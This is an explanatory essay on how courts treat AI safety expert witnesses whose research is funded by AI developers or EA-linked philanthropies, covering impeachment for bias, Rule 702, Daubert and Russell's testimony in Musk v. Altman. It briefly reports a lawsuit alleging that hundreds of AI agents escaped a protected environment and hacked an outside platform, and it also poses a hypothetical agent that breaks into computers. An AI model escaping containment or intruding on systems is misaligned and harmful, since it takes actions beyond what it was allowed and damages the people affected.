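# Industry and philanthropic funding as grounds for attacking AI safety experts in court

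## How an expert witness is attacked for bias

An expert witness is a person with specialist knowledge who gives a court opinions as well as facts. Courts have long heard experts on subjects such as medicine and engineering, and they are beginning to hear experts on AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Companies that build AI and a few philanthropies fund most of the field's researchers. Many of those philanthropies have links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risk from AI. An opposing lawyer can therefore nearly always ask who pays for an AI safety expert's research. Courts have long had to decide how much an expert's funding should count against them, and American judges formed most of their views on this in disputes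 over injuries, land, chemicals and drugs.

Lawsuits about the safety of AI systems have begun. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits asked a California court for an injunction against five AI developers under a statute on unfair business practices. They allege that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. A business that such an agent had damaged could sue for negligence instead.

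To prove negligence, the claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and caused the harm as a result. Jurors can judge from their own experience whether a driver was careless, but few have tested an AI model before release, so they need an expert to explain which tests existed at the time, whether those tests worked and what other developers were doing.

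Each side usually finds, hires and pays (or "retains") its own experts. Rule 706 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) also lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, but judges seldom did so when the law professor Graham surveyed American decisions in *Impeaching the Professional Expert Witness by a Showing of Financial Interest* (1977). At least one prominent AI safety expert has already been retained. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, at a rate of $5,000 an hour, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). The judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," as the case concerned OpenAI's charitable mission.

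The lawyer who calls a witness questions them first, in direct examination, and ordinarily may not ask leading questions, which suggest their own answer. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines. Rule 611 ordinarily allows leading questions in cross-examination, but limits it to the subjects of the direct examination and matters affecting the witness's credibility. Cross-examiners like questions with one-word answers. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit companies, and Musk said yes. After cross-examination, the first lawyer can question the witness again, in redirect examination, usually to repair damage. An expert who has just admitted to taking a large grant can explain, for instance, that the funder had no say over the results.

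### Attacking the witness and attacking the work

Impeachment means attacking a witness's credibility, usually in cross-examination. One common ground is bias, meaning any relationship, interest or commitment that might lead a witness to slant testimony, knowingly or not. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the classic American treatise on evidence, distinguished bias in a narrow sense (favour or hostility towards a party) from interest (a stake in the case) and corruption (a conscious intent to deceive). Graham uses "bias" and "interest" interchangeably when discussing an expert's pay. Corruption remains a much more serious charge, and a lawyer can ask about a grant without accusing anyone of lying.

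The federal rules contain no rule on bias, as the treatise section *Bias Impeachment* points out, but bias is always relevant to a witness's credibility. Rules 408 and 411 bar a party from using settlement offers or liability insurance to prove fault, but a judge may admit either one to prove that a witness is biased. Sources of Proof's *Bias and Pecuniary Interest* (2014), a guide to Missouri practice, lists the expert's financial interest among the most common lines of cross-examination. It quotes a 1930 decision that jurors are "entitled to know in whose interest the witness made the examination" and who paid for it.

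A lawyer who attacks an expert's work rather than their motives asks what data the expert used, whether the method measures what it should, and whether the conclusion follows. The Expert Institute's *Cross-Examining Expert Witnesses*, a guide for trial lawyers, describes a cancer expert who blamed a defendant's product for the plaintiff's T-cell lymphoma. Three months earlier, she had published an article saying that nobody knew what caused that disease. The cross-examiner had her confirm that she wrote it and that she had meant it to be accurate. None of the questions in the guide's extract were about her fee. The judge concluded that her opinion lacked reliable scientific support, and the defendant won.

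Cross-examining an expert on the substance of their testimony is usually hard, because the expert knows the subject better than the lawyer does. Rule 705 makes it harder by allowing an expert to state an opinion without first laying out the data behind it. The opposing lawyer may then have to ask for the data in front of the jurors, and each question gives the expert another chance to teach them. A question about money, by contrast, has a short answer that any juror can follow. The Expert Institute recommends such questions as a "collateral attack", meaning one that concerns the expert more than the case, and says their purpose is to present the witness as a hired gun.

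Two further terms mark the stages at which either attack can do its work.

- **Admissibility** is the question of whether the judge lets the jury hear a piece of evidence at all. For expert opinion the main federal test is Rule 702, under which the party offering the expert must show that the opinion is probably reliable and helpful.
- **Weight** is how much the judge or jury believes evidence that the judge has admitted. Jurors may accept all of an expert's opinion, part of it or none.

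A party that loses the argument over admissibility can still challenge the weight of the expert's testimony. Rule 104 preserves its right to present evidence to the jury about "weight or credibility", which is what questions about funding mostly affect.

### The ties a cross-examiner looks for

The most familiar tie is the witness fee. A party pays the expert for work on the case, which gives the expert a reason to please that party's lawyer. Graham found wide agreement that a cross-examiner may ask whether the expert is receiving a fee, how the expert will calculate it and whether it depends on the result. Most courts also allowed questions about the amount, though a few preferred to limit questions to the fact of payment. Many experts reply that the party is paying for their time, not their testimony. This is partly persuasive, because an hourly fee is the same whatever the expert says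 and the other side's expert is normally paid too. A fee that depends on winning creates a much greater risk of bias, and in 1977 a federal appeals court upheld New York's ban on such fees for experts.

The hope of more work may influence an expert more than a fee already earned. In *Kerfoot v. City of Chicago* (1902), one of the cases in Graham, the city called several experts to value the benefit of street repairs, all of whom had done the same job for the city before. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have let the other side ask how much the city had paid each of them over the past year, because jurors needed to know whether the pay was such "as to make it desirable that the employment should continue". Other courts refused such questions because an expert would then have to justify years of bills. A year later, the Illinois court itself did not let a lawyer compare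 an expert's income from the city with income from elsewhere. Trial judges have wide discretion, so rulings on the same question may differ. According to Sources of Proof, lawyers in Missouri have been able to show that an expert drew 44% of his or her professional income from a single law firm.

Unlike an expert's fee, a research grant is usually given before the lawsuit exists and for other purposes, and the funder may have no part in the case. But grants run out, so a laboratory head who has to pay students and staff next year has a reason to avoid conclusions that would upset the people who decide on renewal. The same worry can influence which questions the laboratory studies, and that influence is harder to see in any single opinion.

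AI developers also support outside researchers in kind, through computing credits, which let them use expensive computers or models for free, and through access to models that the public cannot use or cannot inspect closely. Credits are close to money, since a researcher who loses them can try to raise cash and buy the same computing time elsewhere. Only the company itself can give access to its unreleased model, so a researcher whose work centers on that model may depend on the company more than the size of any grant would suggest. The decisions that Graham collected involve doctors, engineers, accountants and land valuers, so a lawyer who wants to ask about model access has to argue that it is like pay or repeat work.

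A researcher who once worked for an AI developer may still own shares in it, which give them a financial interest in the company's success. How much this could bias their testimony depends on the size of the holding and how far the verdict could move the share price. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that during the Musk trial, Musk's lead lawyer questioned Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about stock worth $30 billion. Brockman was a defendant, not an expert, but a lawyer could ask an expert the same question about a few thousand dollars' worth of stock, though a holding that small would be much weaker evidence of bias.

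Past employment can bias an expert for or against a company. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues, or may have left after a quarrel and want the company to lose. The hope of a future job can bias an expert only towards the employer, and it leaves few documents as evidence. In a small field with a few large employers, a cross-examiner can ask almost any young researcher whether they hope to work for one of them.

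A witness who belongs to a movement may be biased even if no money is involved, because they may want the cause to win or fear losing the respect of friends who share it. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), the US Supreme Court accepted that a witness's membership of the same organisation as a party can be evidence of bias. When a philanthropy pays a researcher who believes in its cause, the lawyer can ask about the grant and the belief together.

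### Experts A and B

A hypothetical case illustrates these questions. A developer releases an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers and damages them. The company sues for negligence, arguing that before release the developer should have run a particular safety test, which checks whether an agent will enter systems without permission.

The developer calls Expert A, who runs a university laboratory funded by several AI developers, including the defendant. A says that the test was not yet sound because its results did not predict how agents behaved once customers used them. The claimant calls Expert B, who works at a research institute funded by an EA-linked philanthropy. B says that careful developers were already running the test.

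The claimant's lawyer might open the cross-examination of Expert A like this:

- "AI developers pay for most of your laboratory's research, don't they?"
- "And the defendant is one of those developers?"
- "You can study its unreleased models only for as long as it lets you?"
- "If this jury finds that careful developers run this test, every company that funds you will have to run it?"

The developer's lawyer might begin with Expert B as follows:

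- "One philanthropy provides most of your institute's budget, doesn't it?"
- "It gives that money because it believes AI could cause a catastrophe?"
- "You believed that too, before anyone hired you for this case?"
- "And your institute would like the law to make tests like this one compulsory?"

Each expert could answer yes to all four questions and still be right about the test. To find out whether either is right, the lawyers would have to ask about the experts' work. Expert A should have to say how many agents the laboratory tried the test on, how often the test gave a false alarm or missed a dangerous agent, and whether A had doubted the test in print before the lawsuit. Expert B should have to name the developers who ran the test, say when they ran it, and show that it was this test and not a looser one with a similar name.

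B's claim is easier to check than A's because it is largely about what certain companies did, which their documents or employees can confirm. If three developers published dated results from the test, jurors don't have to take B's word for it, and attacking B's funding would do little to cast doubt on that fact. A's claim is about whether a method works. Jurors may hear the error rates and still be unable to tell whether they are good enough, and would then have to decide how far to trust A.

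### From a motive to an error

A motive to err does not prove that an expert made a mistake. Philosophers use the term circumstantial *ad hominem* for the fallacy of rejecting a claim because of the speaker's situation without examining the claim. Whether the test is sound does not depend on whether anyone paid Expert A, so it cannot be determined from a grant agreement.

The funding can still matter to a juror who cannot examine the claim. Suppose a juror starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the test was unsound. The juror believes that an expert like A would call the test unsound 90% of the time if it was, and 10% of the time if it was not. A's testimony then raises the juror's estimate to 90%. If the juror then learns who funds the laboratory and decides that A would call a sound test unsound 50% of the time, the same testimony supports an estimate of only about 64% (0.9 divided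 by the sum of 0.9 and 0.5). If the juror decides that A would say "unsound" whatever the truth, the estimate falls back to 50%, but no lower. Impeaching A this way can cancel A's evidence, but the claimant still needs B for evidence that the test was sound.

A financial tie can also produce one-sided testimony without changing anyone's mind. Graham quotes a nineteenth-century complaint that experts "are selected on account of their ability to express a favorable opinion". A lawyer may interview five researchers and retain the one who already agrees with the client, and a funder may choose grantees similarly. The chosen expert can be honest and careful, but the jurors don't hear from the other four.

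Jurors have few other ways to protect themselves. One trial lawyer whom Graham quotes thought it absurd that a jury could detect a fraud, and said that a glib expert with an opinion for sale will often persuade jurors more than a conscientious one. The appeals court that upheld New York's ban on result-based fees also thought false expert testimony was particularly hard for jurors to detect.

A juror might go further and suspect that the developer called an expert with ties because no independent expert would support it. That suspicion would be fair in a field with many independent experts, but it is weak in AI safety, where even a party with an excellent case would struggle to find a qualified witness whom neither the developers nor the philanthropies had ever funded.

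## Whether funding can keep an expert out of court

Cross-examination may make jurors doubt an expert's opinion, but a lawyer who wants to keep them from hearing it at all asks the judge to exclude the expert under Rule 702. Lawyers call this a *Daubert* motion, after the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. A successful motion can end a case before trial, because a claimant who loses the only expert on an essential point has no evidence on that point to put to a jury. Judges almost never exclude an expert because of funding alone, but they sometimes consider when and why the expert did the research, so funding can matter indirectly.

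### The requirements of Rule 702

Before 1993, federal courts commonly asked whether an expert's method was generally accepted in its field, a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, Judge Morgan Christen traced what replaced that test. In *Daubert* (1993) the Supreme Court rejected the *Frye* test and made trial judges gatekeepers who must check that expert testimony is relevant and reliable before a jury hears it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) the Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too wide. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) it extended the gatekeeping duty to experts who are not scientists. An amendment in 2000 wrote these holdings into Rule 702.

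The rule begins with qualification: a witness can be an expert by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party offering the expert must then show that four things are more likely true than not:

- (a) The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- (c) The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods.
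- (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The rule does not mention funding. Expert A, in the hypothetical case above, runs a developer-funded laboratory and says that a safety test was unsound. A judge would decide whether A is qualified by looking at A's training and years of testing agents, regardless of who paid for them. The testimony would help jurors who cannot judge such a test themselves. The other requirements concern how many agents A tried the test on, how A compared the results with the agents' later behaviour, and whether A's conclusion follows from that evidence. The judge could assess all of this without knowing who funds the laboratory.

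A funder can still cause a defect that matters under the rule. Suppose the developer chose the only three models A was allowed to study and withheld its results on twenty others. The judge could find that A's opinion rests on insufficient data. But the same objection would succeed if A's laboratory had taken no money from developers and had tested only three models to save time. A lawyer who finds a suspicious grant therefore has to show how the grant affected the data, the method or the reasoning.

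Arguments of that kind became easier to win on December 1, 2023, when a further amendment to Rule 702 took effect. Many judges had left thin data and poorly applied methods for the jury to weigh, which the drafting committee considered an error. The text now makes explicit that the party offering the expert must first persuade the judge on all four requirements. The committee said the change clarified existing law, and the amendment does not require experts to be independent. A lawyer can use it to challenge weak data, but it provides no new argument against a grant as such.

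*Engilis* shows how an attack on the data can succeed. Peter Engilis had sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his homes in Florida for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, the oncologist Andrew Schneider, used an established method for finding the cause of an illness, which is to list every possible cause and eliminate those that the evidence does not support. Schneider eliminated obesity because a fact sheet listed Engilis as "negative" for it. At a hearing, Monsanto's lawyer showed him medical records that gave Engilis a body mass index of 32.9 in 2000 and 33 in 2014, above the obesity threshold of 30. Schneider conceded that he could not say whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity did not cause this kind of cancer, relying on 34 years of practice and an article he had found on Google the night before.

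The trial judge excluded Schneider's opinion. Engilis had no other evidence that Roundup had caused his cancer, so the judge gave judgment for Monsanto, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both decisions. Some of its earlier opinions had described Rule 702 as having a "liberal thrust" that favoured admission, but Christen wrote that there is "no presumption in favor of admission", and that the jury can weigh an expert's credibility only after the party offering the expert has met the rule's requirements. She added that experience can supply the facts behind an opinion, but the expert has to explain how. The ruling did not rely on Schneider's fee or funding.

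### Why judges leave bias to the jury

Judges usually treat an expert's financial interest as a question of how much weight to give the testimony, not whether to admit it. In *Tagatz v. Marquette University* (1988), a professor who was suing his university for discrimination testified as his own expert. Few grants could give a witness such a direct stake in the verdict, but the Seventh Circuit saw no bar to his testimony. Judge Richard Posner wrote that whoever decides the facts "should be able to discount for so obvious a conflict of interest". In *Cruz-Vázquez v. Mennonite General Hospital* (2010), a malpractice case, the First Circuit reversed a trial judge who had excluded a doctor for apparent bias towards the plaintiffs' side, holding that assessing the doctor's bias was the jury's job.

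Leaving an expert's financial interest for the jury to weigh has a practical basis. Both sides normally pay their experts, so a judge who excluded everyone with a financial interest would have hardly any experts left. Excluding only the worst cases would require a standard for how much money is too much, and Rule 702 doesn't provide one. Jurors can give an opinion partial weight, for instance by relying on it only where other evidence supports it.

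The usual ruling's main weakness is its assumption that jurors can accurately discount testimony for a conflict of interest. Posner's phrase "so obvious" fits the conflict of a professor testifying for himself much better than that of a laboratory whose access to unreleased models depends on a company's goodwill. Jurors may not see why such access matters, or may overreact to it. Those risks are a reason to explain the tie to jurors properly, but they don't make the laboratory's method less reliable, and the judge has to assess the method.

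Credibility can matter to the judge when it bears directly on one of the rule's requirements. In *Elcock v. Kmart* (2000), the Third Circuit gave the example of an expert who claims to have examined the key data, while the other side offers evidence that the expert did not. The judge has to decide whom to believe in order to determine whether the opinion has a basis. A lawyer could similarly ask the judge to decide whether Expert A's funder had removed unfavourable results from a dataset. Proof that the funder merely hoped for a certain result would not be enough.

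Judges are freer to reject sponsored research outside Rule 702, as the Supreme Court did in a footnote to *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008).

### Research done before the lawsuit

The best basis for raising an expert's funding under Rule 702 comes from a later stage of the *Daubert* case itself. Two children with birth defects had sued Merrell Dow, whose morning-sickness drug Bendectin their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The Supreme Court announced its new test and sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, where Judge Alex Kozinski applied the test in 1995. He called it "one very significant fact" whether the experts' opinions grew out of research they had done independently of the litigation or were developed in order to testify.

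Kozinski did not object to experts being paid. "Few experts appear in court merely as an eleemosynary gesture," he wrote, meaning as an act of charity. But he stressed that scientists normally work in a laboratory or in the field, not in a lawyer's office. An expert who reached a finding before being offered a witness fee is less likely to have reached it for the fee. Independent research also has to meet certain standards "to attract funding and institutional support". Because few scientists will already be working on the exact subject of a case, a party can't easily shop around for one with a convenient conclusion.

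An expert without such research could still testify if the party calling the expert offered other objective evidence that the opinion rested on sound science, such as peer-reviewed publication. The children's experts had not published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for Merrell Dow. Kozinski made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, whose practitioners work largely for the courts.

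The committee behind the 2000 amendment listed Kozinski's question among the points judges may consider. Some courts have used it to justify closer scrutiny. In *Johnson v. Manitowoc Boom Trucks* (2007), the Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an engineer who proposed a safer design for a truck-mounted crane. The court allowed judges to apply the other tests of reliability more strictly when an expert has formed an opinion for the lawsuit and has little other experience of the subject.

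Kozinski's question mainly helps a court detect the influence of the witness fee. Research funding counts in an expert's favor, because he took a grant as a sign that somebody outside the case had found the research worth supporting. If Expert A published doubts about the safety test two years before the agent broke into the claimant's computers, A could point to the date, even if the defendant had paid for the study. Expert B could do the same with a survey of developers' testing that an EA-linked philanthropy had funded. A computer scientist who first looked at the test after a call from the claimant's lawyer would have a harder time, despite never having taken a grant from anyone with a stake in AI.

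The law professor Mark Patterson objected to this way of thinking in *Conflicts of Interest in Scientific Expert Testimony* (1999), arguing that a company's research from before a lawsuit can be as slanted as research that a party buys for trial. From the day it starts selling a product, a company wants the product to look safe to customers and regulators, so doing a study before anyone sues doesn't show that the study was independent of the company's interests.

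Research done before a lawsuit can be harder to check than work done for one. An expert hired for a federal case normally has to write a report that sets out every opinion and the data behind it, and the other side can then question the expert about it under oath. But a company that commissioned ten studies years before the lawsuit may have published only the four it liked, and the judge may not know that the other six exist.

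Defenders of Kozinski's approach reply that someone who does research before a dispute cannot tailor it to the legal question, because nobody yet knows what that question will be. They add that a company has some reason to want the truth from its early research, since a hidden defect may later lose it customers or lead to a large award of damages, whereas a party that orders a study for trial mostly wants to win. Finally, they argue that the date of the research was never meant to be decisive, since a judge who finds that a study came before the dispute must still examine its data and methods, and may exclude it.

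These replies are weaker the better the funder could foresee the dispute. Once lawsuits about Bendectin had become common, Merrell Dow could hardly commission research on the drug that looked neutral. AI developers are now in a similar position, because they already face suits over what their agents do and can guess that later ones will be about testing before release. A study that a developer funds today on the value of a particular safety test may predate any lawsuit about that test and still have been designed with one in mind. The reply that judges must look at the methods anyway still holds, but anyone who makes it concedes most of Patterson's point, because the study's date then adds little to what the methods show.

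Kozinski's question also has limits in an AI case. General research on whether a test predicts an agent's behaviour can come before the lawsuit, but an analysis of why a particular agent broke into a company's computers cannot, because the break-in caused the lawsuit. Schneider's opinion on the cause of Engilis's cancer was also prepared for a case, as such opinions nearly always are. Judges therefore have to accept some research done for trial and check its quality directly.

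### Stuart Russell's opinions in *Musk v. Altman*

In 2026 a federal judge applied Rule 702 to Stuart Russell, Musk's expert in the suit against OpenAI. Musk alleged that OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and others had abandoned the company's charitable mission for profit. Before the trial, OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell. In its motion, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, OpenAI called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist". The Midas Project, a nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed in the same suit, replied that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

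Calling a witness a doomer is a charge of bias, because it suggests that his beliefs have distorted his judgment. OpenAI's legal arguments instead concerned the basis of Russell's opinions. According to the San Francisco Bay Area news site Local News Matters, the company did not dispute his credentials at a hearing in March 2026. It said that he had too little scientific authority for his opinions and that they were his personal views.

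Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on March 25, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Russell had summarised his testimony as four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without investment and further progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction.
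- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, despite the safety risks.
- The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately.

The judge found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety. OpenAI argued that his testimony was irrelevant because he had no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices. The judge disagreed, because the power and risks of AI were directly related to Musk's theory that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable commitments in pursuing profit. She also did not think the testimony was unfairly prejudicial, given that Musk himself had started a for-profit AI company. She admitted Russell's opinions on AI's power and risks.

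OpenAI separately attacked Russell's opinion on incentives, arguing that it rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge admitted that opinion too. Russell had cited evidence of massive private investment in AI, and he had long experience in the field, including policy work and co-founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. His role in the association counted as experience under Rule 702 and helped get the opinion admitted, although a cross-examiner could use that role to suggest that he is committed to a cause.

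The judge excluded Russell's opinion on catastrophe. He had cited estimates of the probability that AGI will cause human extinction, which OpenAI called "unsourced hearsay" that he had not analysed himself. Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the estimates as his own. The judge held that an expert cannot merely relay other people's statements. She also relied on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. OpenAI's lawyer had warned at the March hearing that jurors might worry about the risk to themselves and their families.

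Russell's sworn pretrial questioning on December 2, 2025 helps explain the ruling. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* (2026) quotes a passage in which a lawyer asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the extinction risk. Russell called that "the right question" and said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. He took one of them, the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25%, to be a best guess. He argued that people would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and that nothing experts had said suggested the real risk was close to that low. This claim is more careful than any of the percentages, but it still depends on some estimate of the real risk, and Russell could not say how anyone had calculated one.

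The judge did not cite research funding as a reason for the ruling, although OpenAI could have raised it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large EA-linked grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave about $5.5 million to start the research centre that Russell leads at Berkeley. Nothing in the order indicates that OpenAI objected to this money, so the judge did not have to decide whether it mattered. The ruling is therefore only weak authority for the view that funding is irrelevant to admissibility, though it is better evidence of what a well-resourced defendant thought worth arguing under Rule 702.

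### Musk's own incentives

In the same order, by contrast, the judge mostly refused Musk's request to keep out evidence about xAI, his AI company, including its bid for OpenAI's assets in February 2025. She wrote that "Musk's credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". OpenAI could therefore suggest to the jury that Musk was suing a competitor to weaken it. But the judge forbade a "mini-trial" on the details of xAI's articles of incorporation.

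Musk testified as a party about events he had taken part in, so his testimony did not have to pass Rule 702. The judge only had to decide whether his incentives were relevant and whether questions about them would waste time or inflame the jury. An expert faces the same kind of questions, but only after passing Rule 702. The judge's refusal to exclude Russell on three subjects did not protect him from questions about who paid him.

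Two of her other rulings suggest how she might have handled such questions. At the request of Microsoft, another defendant, she barred evidence of family litigation involving an expert named Jonathan Arnold, because it had nothing to do with his qualifications or opinions and might mislead the jury. A research grant is much more closely connected to an expert's opinions than a family dispute is, so she would probably have allowed some questions about a grant. The defendants also complained that Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, had "cherry-picked" convenient factors to conclude that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. She found that he had explained his estimate adequately and held that the complaint went to the weight of his testimony, which was for the jury to decide. A judge who leaves the selective use of evidence to the jury is unlikely to exclude an expert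 merely for having a motive to be selective.

### Russell before the jury

The judge narrowed Russell's testimony further during the trial. On April 30, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo wanted to show the jury a slide that referred to the risk of a catastrophic event. Molo argued that the pretrial order had barred only numerical estimates, according to Piedmont Exedra, another local news site. The judge replied that Russell could not discuss a catastrophe or extinction at all. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she said, "I believe that you believe that," and said it was ironic that his client was developing the same technology.

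Russell took the stand on May 4. He spoke about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and users who become emotionally attached to chatbots, according to the Jamaica Gleaner, and told jurors that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage. His direct examination was limited to 30 minutes. AIChief's *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026), a repost of The Verge's live coverage, reports that the judge upheld an objection during Russell's testimony about jobs. OpenAI's lawyer also got a remark about Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, struck from the record because it was outside the scope of Russell's testimony.

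Accounts of Stuart Russell's fee differ. AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks* (2026), also a repost of The Verge, gives $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 after that. The Jamaica Gleaner's figure of $5,000 is better supported because it comes from the Associated Press. The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour* (2026) gives the same rate, falling to $1,500 after 40 hours. It adds, without naming a source, that Russell expected about $235,000 in total, a fifth of his income for the year, and that Musk's family office handled the payments. At those rates, the total would cover about 63 hours of work.

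A fee of that size gives a cross-examiner an easy line of questions. Yet eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cross-examination narrowed the legal relevance of Russell's testimony. He was there to describe the pressures of the race to AGI, not to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies or review its corporate documents in detail. The judge had refused to exclude him over this gap, but OpenAI could still use it to persuade jurors that he had told them little about the case. No transcript has come to light showing whether OpenAI's lawyers asked Russell who funds his research, either in the December questioning or at trial.

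The jury rejected Musk's suit, which Tabios (2026) values at $150 billion in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict is poor evidence of what jurors thought of Russell. They could have believed everything he said about AI and still found that Musk had not proved his claims about OpenAI's charitable mission.

Fortune reported that Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers a trial on the safety risks of AI might come "one day in a federal court in this country". In a negligence trial of that kind, general testimony like Russell's would be easier to exclude. Jurors would have to judge a particular developer's precautions, and an expert who had not studied any developer's precautions could give them little help. The companies hold much of the necessary information. A claimant's expert can obtain some of it through the lawsuit, but researchers to whom developers have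 already given access start with an advantage. The requirement for sufficient facts and data may therefore favour experts with close ties to the industry.

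## The argument against developer-funded researchers

Once a judge admits an expert, the other side's lawyer can put the expert's funding before the jury. If AI developers support the expert's research, the questions usually build an argument in four steps:

1. The expert's research depends on developers.
2. Developers gain from some findings and lose from others.
3. Dependence of this kind shifts what researchers find, or which questions they study.
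4. The jury should therefore believe this expert's opinion less.

A lawyer seldom states this whole argument aloud. Jurors who hear that developers pay for most of Expert A's laboratory will infer the rest, and may infer too much. The expert's side can reply to every step, though some replies are much better than others.

### How developers support outside research

Some grants come directly from an AI company. In September 2026 OpenAI invited proposals for $5 million in research grants on how generative AI affects teenagers, with up to $1 million per award. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) quotes the scoring criteria, which include whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies. In November OpenAI pledged another $2 million to a research network on children's safety (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*).

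Developers also pool their money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in October 2023 they and several philanthropic partners set up a fund that now exceeds $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so a new grantee can't point to an independent administrator as a safeguard against the companies' influence. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, that share more than $5 million. They include the universities of Toronto and Illinois, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

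Developers' money can also reach researchers through a government. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund can also provide computing credits. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence how the fund selects projects. A cross-examiner could point out that the advisory board includes a scientist from Google DeepMind. But most of the board are academics, and a grantee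 accused of being favoured by OpenAI has a good answer, which is that a government institute made the selection.

Fellowships tie researchers more closely to a developer. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week for four months and adds about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $125,000 per fellow in total. The fellows work with the company's researchers on projects that fit its priorities, and over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time job offer. A cross-examiner usually has little evidence that a young researcher hopes to work for a particular company, so that figure is useful. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship, from September 2026 to February 2027, with a stipend, mentors and computing support but no access to its internal systems.

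Companies also support researchers with computing power and, more rarely, privileged access to their models. The chipmaker Nvidia has pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to AI safety researchers in Britain, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would evaluate its models and safeguards in a secure environment on its premises. One of them, Apollo Research, also holds a grant from a fund that OpenAI helps to finance, and a lawyer would ask about both the access and the grant.

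Paid evaluations will soon be more common. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in a company they audit and that other team members disclose theirs.

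Funding that does not come directly from a developer can still be tied to one. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* states that the foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year on several causes, including "AI resilience". Independent philanthropies are not wholly separate from developers either. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) explains that the next wave of their spending on AI safety depends on AI companies' stock market listings.

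### Who can stop a paper

A developer's power over publication can matter more than the size of its grant. If a laboratory needs the developer's permission to publish, jurors may hear only about the results the developer liked.

The public terms of most research grants don't give developers a veto over the research. Under OpenAI's $2 million grant for research on children, the teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Alignment Project mentions a veto in describing its grants. The two fellowship announcements don't reserve one, and both companies expect fellows to produce research that others can use. However, a company has less need of a veto if its staff help choose the topic and supervise the work.

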